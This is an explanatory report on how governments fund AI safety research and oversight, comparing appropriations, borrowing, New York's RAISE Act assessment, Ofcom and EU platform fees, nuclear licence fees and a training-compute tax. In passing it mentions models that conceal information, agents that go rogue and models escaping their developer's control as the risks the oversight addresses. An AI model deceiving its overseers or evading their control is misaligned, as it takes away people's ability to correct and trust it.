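# Paying for AI safety research and oversight: levies on developers or public borrowing

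## What AI safety funding pays for and where the money comes from now

AI safety funding pays for finding out whether advanced AI systems are dangerous, making them safer, and enforcing rules on the companies that build them. Most of the concern is about frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. Statutes usually identify these developers by compute, the processing used to train or run a model, and sometimes by revenue as well. Compute is often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Since late 2023, several governments have set up institutes to study these models, funded almost entirely from general budgets. Whether governments should keep funding them this way is disputed. Some researchers and legislators want developers to pay through fees or taxes. Others favor public borrowing, to be repaid later, and still others rely on money that the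 industry itself provides.

### Research, evaluation and enforcement

Safety researchers look for methods that remain useful from one model to the next, such as ways to detect when a system is concealing something, keep it within its instructions, or protect it from misuse. Governments distribute much of the money for this work as grants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened a £5 million Challenge Fund in 2025 with up to £200,000 for each project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised to give priority to projects that would not go ahead without the grant.

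Evaluation means testing a particular model, often before its release, to learn what it can do and where its safeguards fail. AISI does this in Britain. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, NIST asked for $11 million more for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million more for research and published evaluations. With the extra money, it expects to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve instead of five from 2029. Each report describes one model, and developers replace their models within months, so the expense recurs with every release.

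Funding a centre does not guarantee that it will publish its research. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), found in November that the American centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The centre had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the budget documents still use the older name and its abbreviation, CAISI.

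Enforcement needs investigators, lawyers and a statute that lets them demand documents, order changes or impose fines. AISI has no such powers, and a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint in September 2026 described its dealings with the AI companies as voluntary. The U.S. Department of Commerce likewise made CAISI the industry's main contact for testing and joint research, and tasked it with developing guidelines. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission, which can fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

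The UK has only recently funded anything close to enforcement. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reported that the 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* described an earlier £2.7 million for "regulator capability in AI", but its examples are of regulators using AI in their own work, such as a tool to speed up approvals for clean energy. The same announcement put £11 million into tools for private firms that check AI systems, which is funding for evaluation rather than enforcement.

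### Wages and machines

Staff are the recurring cost. NIST wants to add 34 posts at CAISI: 21 at a salary of $143,913, ten at $169,279 and three support posts at $77,771. These salaries total $4.95 million a year. NIST budgeted only $3.71 million for the first year because it expects the posts to be vacant for a quarter of the year while it recruits, so the wage bill would rise in the second year even if it added no more posts. The first-year salaries make up less than a quarter of the $16.1 million increase. The rest has to cover benefits and everything else that testing requires. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and many of them took a pay cut to join, according to Mint.

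Capital spending buys assets that last for years, such as buildings and computing clusters. Britain funds its large computers outside AISI's budget. The 2025 spending review, which gave AISI £240 million, also pledged up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* article also lists a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the state's pool of AI computing. Spending on such purchases is concentrated at the start, with electricity, maintenance and eventual replacement to fund later. Companies can also donate computing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory.

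Accounting labels are a poor guide to which costs recur. For 2025/26, DSIT reported a capital budget of £14.5 billion and a day-to-day budget of £1.2 billion. It put its research and development budget for the same year at £13.9 billion. The day-to-day budget is too small to cover that research, so most of it must count as capital, including grants that pay scientists' wages. If a government's fiscal rules allow it to borrow for investment but not for running costs, whether it can borrow to pay a safety researcher's salary may depend on which budget the salary comes from.

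### Terms for raising public money

An *appropriation* is money that a legislature allocates from the general budget, usually year by year. CAISI is funded this way. The draft bill for fiscal 2027 from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draws its funds "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated", so the spending is not tied to any particular tax or taxpayer.

A *levy* is a compulsory charge on a defined group of firms, such as a yearly payment from every company that trains a model above a set amount of compute. The *tax base* is the quantity on which the government charges the levy, which is compute in this example but can be revenue, profit or shares in others. The firm that pays the levy may pass the cost on to customers, staff or shareholders, and economists call the final distribution of that cost the *incidence*.

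Legislators can set the rate of a levy in two ways. A *regulatory fee* divides the cost of overseeing firms among them, as New York does with its assessment on large AI developers. A *corrective tax*, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, is meant to make a firm bear the harm or risk it imposes on others. The standard example is a tax on a power station's carbon emissions. Falling revenue can be a sign that a corrective tax is working, because firms have cut back on whatever caused the harm, whereas a regulatory fee that raises too little to cover the cost of oversight has failed.

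*Earmarking*, or hypothecation, reserves the proceeds of a levy for a stated purpose. The US Crime Victims Fund illustrates the mechanism, although the fines it collects are not levies in this sense. It uses fines, fees and other penalties to pay for compensation and services for victims. Earmarked income can still run low. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes $1.95 billion available from the fund but expresses concern about its ability to support victims in future years.

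Federal law requires American agencies to send the money they collect to the Treasury unless Congress makes an exception. The Senate draft would let the International Trade Administration keep and use $12 million in fees towards a budget of $590 million. NIST reports no fee income in the account that pays for CAISI, so any charge on AI developers to support the centre would probably need a similar exception.

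*Deficit finance* means paying for public spending with borrowed money instead of current taxes or fees. A government that spends $100 and collects $80 sells bonds for the other $20. It must later repay the bondholders with interest, and it may borrow again to do so.

### What the national institutes receive

DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. Press accounts say that AISI received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, but the £240 million is the total for those four later years, not an additional lump sum. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. In cash terms, it is a nine per cent cut followed by a freeze, and inflation will reduce its value further.

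The Treasury allocated an additional £120 million to AISI in October 2026. If the government spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year in total.

In the United States, the often-quoted $10 million for CAISI is a ceiling. The explanatory statement to the fiscal 2026 spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, reserves at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. NIST uses a base of $11 million for CAISI, and its 2027 request would raise that to $27 million, a figure that the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) repeats. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million instead, apparently because it counts towards CAISI about $0.9 million of routine cost adjustments for all of NIST's AI work.

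Neither amount is available to spend. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits an appropriation, so Congress must still vote to provide the money. Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

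The vote has been delayed. In late September, Senate appropriators had not even agreed on overall totals, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Congress had passed no regular spending bill by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) describes a stopgap law that runs to 11 December and keeps military construction largely at the previous year's level. In November, the Associated Press still reported CAISI's budget as $10 million.

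| Institute | Period | Amount | Origin of the money | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million | DSIT research budget | DSIT |
| UK AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | DSIT research budget | DSIT |
| UK AISI | Announced October 2026 | £120 million in addition | 2026 Budget | HM Treasury |
| US CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Annual appropriation to NIST | Federal Budget IQ |
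| US CAISI | Fiscal 2027, requested | $27 million | Annual appropriation, pending | NIST |

Other governments also draw on general public funds. Canada announced C$50 million over five years when it launched its institute in November 2024. Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, said the country's institute would receive its funding in the mid-year budget update (Sinha, 2025, *Australia to establish AI safety institute*). Japan housed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a state body, and the EU AI Office draws on the EU budget through the Commission. Both share staff and overheads with a much larger parent body, so it is hard to separate out their spending for a like-for-like comparison.

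### Public budgets beside industry spending

AISI and CAISI together have roughly $90 million. CAISI has $10 million, and AISI's basic funding of £60 million for 2026/27 is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million into $161 million.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after the first-quarter results. At that pace, they would spend $90 million in a little over an hour. In August 2026 Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. The two institutes' budgets together equal less than 0.1% of these two developers' combined $105 billion.

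Both ratios are rough. The four companies build data centres for many customers and for uses other than frontier training. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's revenue over a whole year, and it is not profit. The public figure leaves out NIST's other AI work and university grants, and developers also fund their own safety research. Even if the true public figure were ten times as large, it would be below one per cent of the revenue of two companies. That suggests the industry could afford a levy on this scale. It does not settle how much society ought to spend, and some economists' estimates of that are far larger.

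### Why an appropriation is already partly borrowed

A government that runs a deficit pays its bills from a single pool of taxes and borrowed money. Nobody can say which dollar in CAISI's budget came from a bond sale. On average, the borrowed share of each programme equals the deficit's share of total spending. For a decision about a *new* programme, though, the average is the wrong measure. What counts is the change:

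extra borrowing = new spending − new revenue − cuts elsewhere

If Congress votes $500 million for AI safety and changes nothing else, federal borrowing rises by $500 million, whereas pairing the programme with a levy that raises the same sum leaves borrowing unchanged. The federal debt is already above $40 trillion, as Steptoe notes, and the legal limit is $41.1 trillion.

Money for AI safety could come from cuts to other programmes. Compared with 2026, NIST's 2027 request adds $17 million for AI and, within the same group of programmes, cuts $28 million from quantum science and $19 million from biotechnology. The expansion of CAISI would then come at the expense of other researchers rather than future taxpayers. The Senate committee also has a fixed allocation for all the departments in its bill, about $81 billion for 2027, so a larger sum for one office leaves less for the rest unless Congress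 raises the total.

Governments do raise budget ceilings, however, and new programmes are one reason they do so. The choice is therefore often between an earmarked levy and a general budget that funds extra spending by borrowing. People who favour "ordinary public funding" over a charge on developers may be choosing debt without arguing for it. Opponents of borrowing for AI safety are in effect objecting to part of how governments already pay for it.

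### An illustrative programme

The ways of paying are easier to compare using an example programme that spends $500 million a year on safety research and oversight for ten years, or $5 billion in total, without adjusting for inflation. The amount is an assumption chosen for its scale, not an estimate of the right amount. The annual spending is about five and a half times the combined 2026 funding of AISI and CAISI, on the figures above, and five times what Obernolte thinks CAISI needs.

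The programme covers research grants, evaluation and enforcement. Most of its cost is assumed to recur because staff are needed every year, but some is for computing equipment that the government could buy early. The government could therefore front-load part of the programme, which means spending early against later income. It could do this only to a limited extent, because it is easier to buy ten years' worth of machines in the first year than to hire ten years' worth of evaluators.

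A $500 million charge would take just under 0.5 per cent of the $105 billion in annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic. Borrowing the whole $5 billion would add about one part in 8,000 to the federal debt, before interest. Either source could cover the sum, but the example doesn't settle which one should.

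## Charging developers the cost of their own oversight

Banks, drug companies and nuclear power stations already pay regulatory fees in the United States. Large AI developers will also pay such fees in New York from January 2027.

### Why the supervised should pay

The case for a fee starts from the fact that developers make the spending necessary. New York's new AI office will read reports about models that might help someone build a weapon or escape their developer's control. Developers create that work by training the models, and they earn revenue from them, so they have more reason to pay for it than a taxpayer who has never used a chatbot. Britain's government has applied this reasoning to social media and search engines. In *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, Kendall (2025) wrote as technology secretary that companies earning revenue from online services should cover the costs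 of regulating them.

A fee treats oversight as one of the costs of making a product safe to sell, which the product's price normally includes. One can object that the public should contribute because the office makes it safer, but hauliers pay for the brakes on their lorries, which also make the public safer.

A fee also spares the overseer some of the competition for funding that CAISI faces every year. If developers release twice as many models, checking them costs more, but the overseer can bill the developers for the increase instead of taking money from other research, such as quantum physics.

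A fee appeals to developers because the government may collect only what supervision costs, and cannot raise the rate because developers had a profitable year or because schools need money. Paying the fee also gives developers a reason to look closely at how the overseer spends its budget, though they may simply want it to spend less. Whether an overseer can stay independent of the firms that fund it is a separate dispute.

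### New York's assessment on large developers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that developers must send this office several kinds of report, including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The department already funds most of its work through levies on the financial firms it regulates, so its staff know the method.

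Who pays depends on the models a company trains and on its revenue. The text of S. 8828 on the New York State Senate website defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so a small laboratory inside a large technology group would meet the revenue threshold through its owner.

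The definition excludes companies that only host other firms' models or build applications on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Act also exempts academic research at New York's universities and the Empire AI consortium, a research centre that the state helps to fund.

Section 1428 contains the charge, and the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives its current wording. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, while the threshold for publicly traded companies is 50%. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially.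 The office will publish a list of developers that have filed.

The department then assesses large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the Act, including indirect costs. Section 1428 does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. The department could use revenue, training compute or the number of models, or it could charge every developer the same amount. Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act, and a formula would naturally belong in those rules. Without one, a developer cannot calculate its bill. The disclosure statement does not have to include revenue or compute, although the office can demand further information.

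The wording also makes large developers pay for more than their own oversight. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and tell the office about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Handling those reports is part of administering the Act, but only large developers share the expense, so a start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue pays nothing for its oversight.

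The penalties for ignoring section 1428 are modest. After notice and a hearing, the office may impose $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, which comes to $365,000 over a year. It may also demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean the arrears alone or a second sum of the same size on top of them. Late payment carries no daily penalty. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one, but these penalties cover violations involving documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own safety framework, not unpaid assessments.

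A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed its statement and paid its share of the oversight costs. This makes the charge much like a licence fee.

### What each developer might owe

The Act sets no budget for the office, so the calculations here assume $10.4 million a year, an unconfirmed figure that has circulated. If six developers split that sum equally, each would pay about $1.73 million. The table compares this with a split by revenue for six imaginary firms. Firms A and B represent diversified technology groups, C and D are about the size of Anthropic and OpenAI, and E and F represent younger developers.

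| Firm | Annual revenue | Equal share | Equal share as % of revenue | Share by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 billion | $1.73 million | 0.0004% | $5.86 million |
| B | $200 billion | $1.73 million | 0.0009% | $2.93 million |
| C | $65 billion | $1.73 million | 0.0027% | $0.95 million |
| D | $40 billion | $1.73 million | 0.0043% | $0.59 million |
| E | $4 billion | $1.73 million | 0.043% | $59,000 |
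| F | $1 billion | $1.73 million | 0.17% | $15,000 |

The choice of formula changes firm F's bill more than a hundredfold, but even the larger amount is only 0.17% of its revenue. F could afford either, so the dispute over shares is about fairness. If the cost were split by revenue, A and B would pay 85% of the total, although most of their income might come from advertising or online shopping. The department could count only revenue from AI, but then it would have to decide how much of a search engine's income is due to the model that writes its summaries.

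Charging by the number of models or reports would track the office's workload more closely than either method. But it would also discourage developers from filing reports that a safety regulator needs.

Each firm's share also depends on how many firms pay. If three of the six firms left the market and the office's costs stayed the same, each remaining firm's equal share would double to $3.47 million.

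### Ofcom's percentage of worldwide revenue

Regulators elsewhere have already had to choose a formula. The table sets out three systems, each with a different basis for dividing the bill.

| Fee | Who pays | Basis for each share | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, online safety | Providers with at least £250 million of qualifying worldwide revenue, unless UK revenue is below £10 million | The same percentage of that revenue for all | Ofcom's annual cost of regulating online safety |
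| European Commission, Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Number of EU users | 0.05% of a provider's worldwide net income |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Licence holders and applicants | Hourly charges, plus an annual fee for each class of licence | The budget Congress votes, less excluded activities |

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has also been responsible since 2023 for policing harmful content under the Online Safety Act. Part 6 of the Act, *Duties of providers of regulated services*, requires Ofcom to aim for fees that equal its yearly online safety costs. The government's *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* describes the intended result as "cost neutral to the exchequer".

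The calculation, as set out in Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025), runs as follows. Providers work out their qualifying worldwide revenue, which is the income connected with the parts of a service where users meet user-generated content, search results or pornography. Those at or above £250 million notify Ofcom, unless their revenue from British users is below £10 million. Ofcom then adds up the revenue of everyone liable and divides its costs by the total:

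tariff = Ofcom's cost to recover ÷ combined qualifying revenue of all payers

If the costs were £80 million and the payers' combined revenue were £320 billion, the tariff would be 0.025%. A platform with £1 billion of qualifying revenue would owe £250,000.

That hypothetical tariff is within the 0.02–0.03% range that Ofcom had indicated, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026). At those rates, a firm just over the threshold would pay £50,000 to £75,000, and one with £100 billion in revenue would pay £20 million to £30 million. Ofcom had to examine revenue figures from more than 40 providers before it could set the exact tariff. It has since set the tariff for 2026/27 and sent the invoices in October 2026. If it collects too much or too little, it carries the difference into the next year's calculation.

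Even when the charge is a single percentage, agreeing on the revenue it applies to takes work. A company that earns money from both regulated services and other things must divide the income on a "just and reasonable" basis and explain its method. Ofcom had to formally demand information from some providers because their notifications left too much out. New York would face the same difficulty if it tried to separate a technology group's AI revenue from the rest.

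Ofcom also had to build its online safety team before it could charge anyone for it. Receipts from radio spectrum licences helped to cover the cost in the meantime. Ofcom's *Section 400 Accounts 2025-2026* records that it retained £155.1 million of these receipts that year, and part of the money supported online safety. The ministerial guidance in *Online Safety Act 2023* provides for additional fees to recoup the start-up costs. The platforms will therefore pay for the early years too, but only because Ofcom could first draw on money from elsewhere.

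Meta is challenging Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue to set fees in court. Its lawyers argued that this method leaves "a handful of companies" paying most of Ofcom's costs, even though the Act covers a wide range of services (News, *Meta challenges UK media regulator over fees, fines*, 2026). The case also matters for fines, which can be much larger than the fee, because Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of the same revenue figure. *Meta's UK online safety fee challenge set for October; interventions accepted* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Epic Games and the trade group CCIA support Meta's view that only UK revenue should count, while the child protection group 5Rights supports Ofcom.

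Ofcom told the court that it had "struck a careful balance" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*). The judge had brought the hearing forward from late November (High Court order, *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom*, 2026). On 30 October, the court had not yet ruled on the fees, but that day it rejected a separate challenge by Meta, TikTok and X to Ofcom's demands for data (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*).

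Meta is right that the charge falls heavily on a few firms, but so would any fee proportional to revenue when a few firms earn most of the industry's revenue. Counting only UK revenue would make little difference. Meta's better argument is that Ofcom protects British users, so income from Brazil is a poor measure of the work a platform creates for the regulator. A developer could make the same argument in New York, where a state office might base its supervision charges on worldwide sales. But a model trained in one place can cause harm in another, and the cost of reading a risk assessment does not depend on how many customers live in the state.

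### The European Commission's fee and the problem of losses

The European Commission supervises very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. Article 43 lets it charge them an annual fee to cover the estimated cost, and the first round of fees totalled about €45 million. The Commission divides the cost mainly by each service's average monthly users in the EU. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net profit for the previous financial year.

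Because of the cap, firms that lose money pay nothing, and their share moves to profitable firms, up to those firms' own caps. Suppose supervision costs €10 million and two platforms have equal numbers of users, so each starts with a €5 million share. The first made a profit of €20 billion, so its cap is €10 million. The second lost €2 billion, so its cap is zero and its €5 million share moves to the first. If the first had made only €12 billion, its cap would be €6 million and the remaining €4 million would have to come from elsewhere.

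Meta complained that under a profit cap, a company that reports a loss pays nothing, even if it has a huge number of users and takes up a lot of the supervisors' time. The problem would be worse for AI, because frontier developers can spend more on chips and training than they earn, and the faster one expands, the larger its losses may be. A fast-growing developer with losses would get its oversight free, while a slower-growing and more profitable rival paid for both. Basing the fee on revenue avoids this problem, but it charges firms that have no profit to pay from.

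Meta and TikTok took the Commission to the EU's General Court, which ruled in their favour on 10 September 2025. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual decisions that set each company's fee. The judges held that, because the count was an essential part of the fee, the method should have been adopted in a delegated act, a type of legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block.

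The court annulled those decisions but kept them in effect for up to a year after the judgment became final, so the companies did not get their money back immediately. The Commission responded that the ruling required only a procedural correction. It said it would write the method into a delegated act and then issue new fee decisions.

The companies won on procedure, without overturning the principle of the fee or the profit cap. New York could face a similar complaint, though American courts would apply different law. The RAISE Act names no basis for the charge, whereas the Digital Services Act at least named users. If the department chose a formula and sent out invoices, a developer could argue that the formula should have gone through public rulemaking first.

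### Nuclear licensees and the limits of the bill

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has recovered most of its budget from the industry since the early 1990s. When its staff review a firm's application or inspect its plant, the NRC charges the firm by the hour, at about $300 in recent years. It recovers shared costs, such as writing rules that apply to every reactor, through annual fees set for each class of licensee. Every operating power reactor pays the same annual fee, recently more than $5 million.

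Equal fees work reasonably well for power reactors because the reactors resemble one another and need similar supervision. AI developers differ far more in size and in what they release, so the hourly charge would suit them better. If a government evaluator spent 2,000 hours testing one model, it could bill the developer for those hours without any dispute over worldwide revenue. However, the developer would then have a direct financial interest in a short test.

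The nuclear system also had trouble as reactors closed in the 2010s, because fewer plants remained to pay the shared costs. Congress capped the annual fee per reactor in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019.

Under the same law, licensees do not have to fund some work, including university research and the development of rules for advanced reactors. Owners of existing plants gain little from rules for a technology they do not use, so general taxpayers pay for developing those rules. The fees do pay for research that helps the NRC regulate existing plants, such as studies of how reactor materials age.

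Congress still sets the NRC's budget each year, and the fees then reimburse the Treasury. The guidance in *Online Safety Act 2023* explains that British ministers cap what Ofcom may spend on online safety. These controls weaken the claim that a fee-funded budget grows with the industry. An overseer with twice the work must still persuade politicians to let it spend more, though this should be easier when taxpayers aren't paying.

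### The fee that California dropped

California considered a fee on AI developers before New York did. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and its early drafts would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have certified to the division that they met the bill's safety requirements. The division could have charged a fee for each certification, up to the reasonable cost of administering the law, and the fees would have gone into a dedicated fund.

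The fee drew much less attention than the bill's rules on liability and shutdown. In August 2024, as part of wider concessions, legislators removed the division that was to set and collect the fee and created a smaller board instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month for other reasons, arguing that a law based on the size and cost of models could miss dangerous smaller ones.

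California passed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, in 2025. It relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and has no equivalent of New York's assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists New York's registration programme for developers among the differences between the two laws. Legislators dropped the funding in SB 1047 along with the agency it was meant to support, so the bill shows little about whether a fee can work or whether legislators object to one in principle.

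### Where a fee becomes a tax

Whether a charge is a fee or a tax can affect whether it is legal. Legislatures usually keep the power to tax for themselves, and some must pass taxes by a larger majority than other laws. If a court decides that a fee is really a tax, it may strike the fee down because the wrong body set it or too few legislators voted for it.

In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the US Supreme Court interpreted a general statute on agency fees as letting an agency charge a firm for the value of a service to that firm, but not for benefits to the public at large. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the court upheld a law that told the transport department to recover the cost of pipeline safety programmes from pipeline operators. Congress may make firms pay for work that mainly benefits the public, whether the charge is called a fee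 or a tax, as long as it clearly authorises the agency to collect it. A federal AI fee would therefore need an explicit statute, and CAISI could not charge developers on its own authority.

State law can be stricter. California charged paint makers and other companies that had contributed to lead pollution, and used the money to test and help exposed children. In *Sinclair Paint Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1997), the state's Supreme Court accepted the charge as a regulatory fee, even though it paid for dealing with harm rather than inspecting factories. Business groups disliked the result, and in 2010 voters approved Proposition 26, which treats a state charge as a tax unless it fits one of a few exceptions, such as the reasonable cost of licences, inspections and audits. A new tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature.

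Under the *Sinclair* approach, a state could argue that AI developers create a risk and should pay for research into reducing it, but a fee for the same research would be much easier to challenge under Proposition 26. New York's courts also expect a regulatory fee to be reasonably related to the cost of regulation, and section 1428 stays well within that limit because it covers only the cost of administering the Act.

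### How much of a safety programme a fee could fund

If the New York office's budget is $10.4 million, it would amount to about 2% of the illustrative programme of $500 million a year. Raising $500 million from OpenAI and Anthropic alone would require a rate 16 to 24 times what Ofcom expected to charge. The rate is only part of the difficulty, because a cost-recovery fee suits some of the programme's three kinds of work much better than others.

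Enforcement is the kind of oversight best suited to this charge, because investigators examine particular companies and those companies caused the expense. Evaluation can also be suitable if the law makes it part of a developer's obligations. The RAISE Act requires developers to describe their own risk assessments and any use of outside evaluators, but it does not require the office to test models. The office could add reporting requirements under section 1429, but running a laboratory would go far beyond collecting more reports. A future statute could require a public evaluator to examine each frontier model and let it bill the developer by the hour, as the NRC does.

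Research grants are the hardest cost to justify charging to developers. If a university team found a way to detect when a model is hiding information, an overseer could use the method on every model it tests, so a legislature might reasonably count some of the work as a cost of oversight. The NRC's research on existing reactors is a precedent. But the same grant programme would also support work on systems that nobody has built and ideas that turn out not to work, and the benefits would go to smaller developers, foreign companies and the public. The argument that firms are only covering the cost of their own oversight weakens as the research they pay for becomes less related to them.

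The same problem affects testing when a model's developer is outside the government's jurisdiction. CAISI evaluates foreign systems as well as American ones, and developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download them without becoming a customer. If such a developer has no office or revenue in the country, the government cannot bill it. The government can either charge domestic firms for testing their competitor's model or pay for the test itself.

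## Taxing compute, revenue or ownership to pay for safety research

A tax, unlike a regulatory fee, doesn't have to match the cost of overseeing the firms that pay it. The legislature can spend the revenue on safety research, schools or anything else.

### The case for charging more than oversight costs

Much safety research is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others, and those who paid for it can't easily keep others from using it. For example, every developer and government could use a published method for detecting concealment. A developer that paid the whole cost of such research would share the benefit with its competitors, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to pay. As a result, the industry as a whole will probably spend too little.

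Governments usually fund public goods from taxes, but they still have to decide which taxpayers should pay. If everyone benefits from safety research, everyone could contribute through income tax. A special tax on AI companies therefore needs a separate justification. One is that developers create the risk that the research is supposed to reduce. Another is that developers and their shareholders collect a large part of the gains from AI, so they can afford the tax and, on many views of fairness, ought to pay it.

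In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Carnegie Mellon researchers Faivre and Cen (2026) name three purposes that a tax on AI can serve. It can discourage harmful activity by making it more expensive, redistribute money from those who gain to those who lose, and fund regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, tools and enforcement that AI laws depend on but don't pay for. Faivre and Cen favour AI taxes in general but don't recommend a particular one. They thank the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has called for an AI tax, for comments on the paper.

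Their main advice is to choose the tax base according to the tax's purpose. A corrective tax should fall on the harmful activity or its closest measurable proxy. Profits and revenue suit redistribution, because they show who has gained. To fund oversight, a government could charge for whatever creates the need for it, such as frontier training compute.

A tax to fund the illustrative programme of $500 million a year is much easier to set than one meant to correct for harm, because the government needs to know only the budget and the size of the tax base. A corrective tax has to match the expected harm. For a training run that might cause $10 trillion of damage, the tax should be $10 million if the chance of that damage is one in a million, and $1 billion if it is one in ten thousand. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth, and Faivre and Cen accept that such estimates are speculative.

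Faivre and Cen also argue that a tax would be easier to pass than other AI laws. The US Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule lets senators strike out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A tax on compute would probably survive this rule, while a requirement to submit models for testing probably would not. The president could still veto the bill.

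### Training compute

A tax on training compute charges developers for the operations they use to build a model. Developers can estimate the number from the model's design:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 80 trillion tokens would take about 4.8×10^26 FLOP. The other method of estimating training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved.

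The second figure is easier for an outsider to check. Large cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training, according to *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for taxing tokens. A tax office could compare those records with the developer's return. But a developer that owns its data centres holds all the records itself.

If developers carried out twenty training runs a year of 5×10^26 FLOP each, they would use 10^28 FLOP in total. A tax of $5 per 10^20 FLOP would then raise $500 million a year, or $25 million from each run. Some runs are likely to be larger. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) said in January that the largest were approaching 10^27 FLOP, and a run of that size would be taxed $50 million.

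Suppose a rented chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Performing 10^20 operations would take about 69 hours and cost $139, so a $5 tax would add a little under 4% to the cost of training. As chips improve and the same operations become cheaper, a fixed $5 tax would add a larger percentage.

Most proposals would exempt small models. If the tax applied to every operation in any run above 10^26 FLOP, a run just over the threshold would owe $5 million and a run just under it would owe nothing, so developers near the threshold would stop early. The government could avoid this jump by taxing only the operations beyond the first 10^26, but it would then need a rate of $6.25 to raise the same amount from the twenty runs.

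A developer could also train its model abroad and import the finished file, or train it less and let it compute for longer when it answers questions, which often improves the answers. A tax that also covered this computing, known as inference, would close that gap. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering ChatGPT's users took roughly 10^27 FLOP a year, as much as two of the runs in the example, and they call the estimate conservative.

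The revenue would be erratic. If developers carried out ten large training runs one year instead of twenty, the programme would lose half its income but still have to pay its staff.

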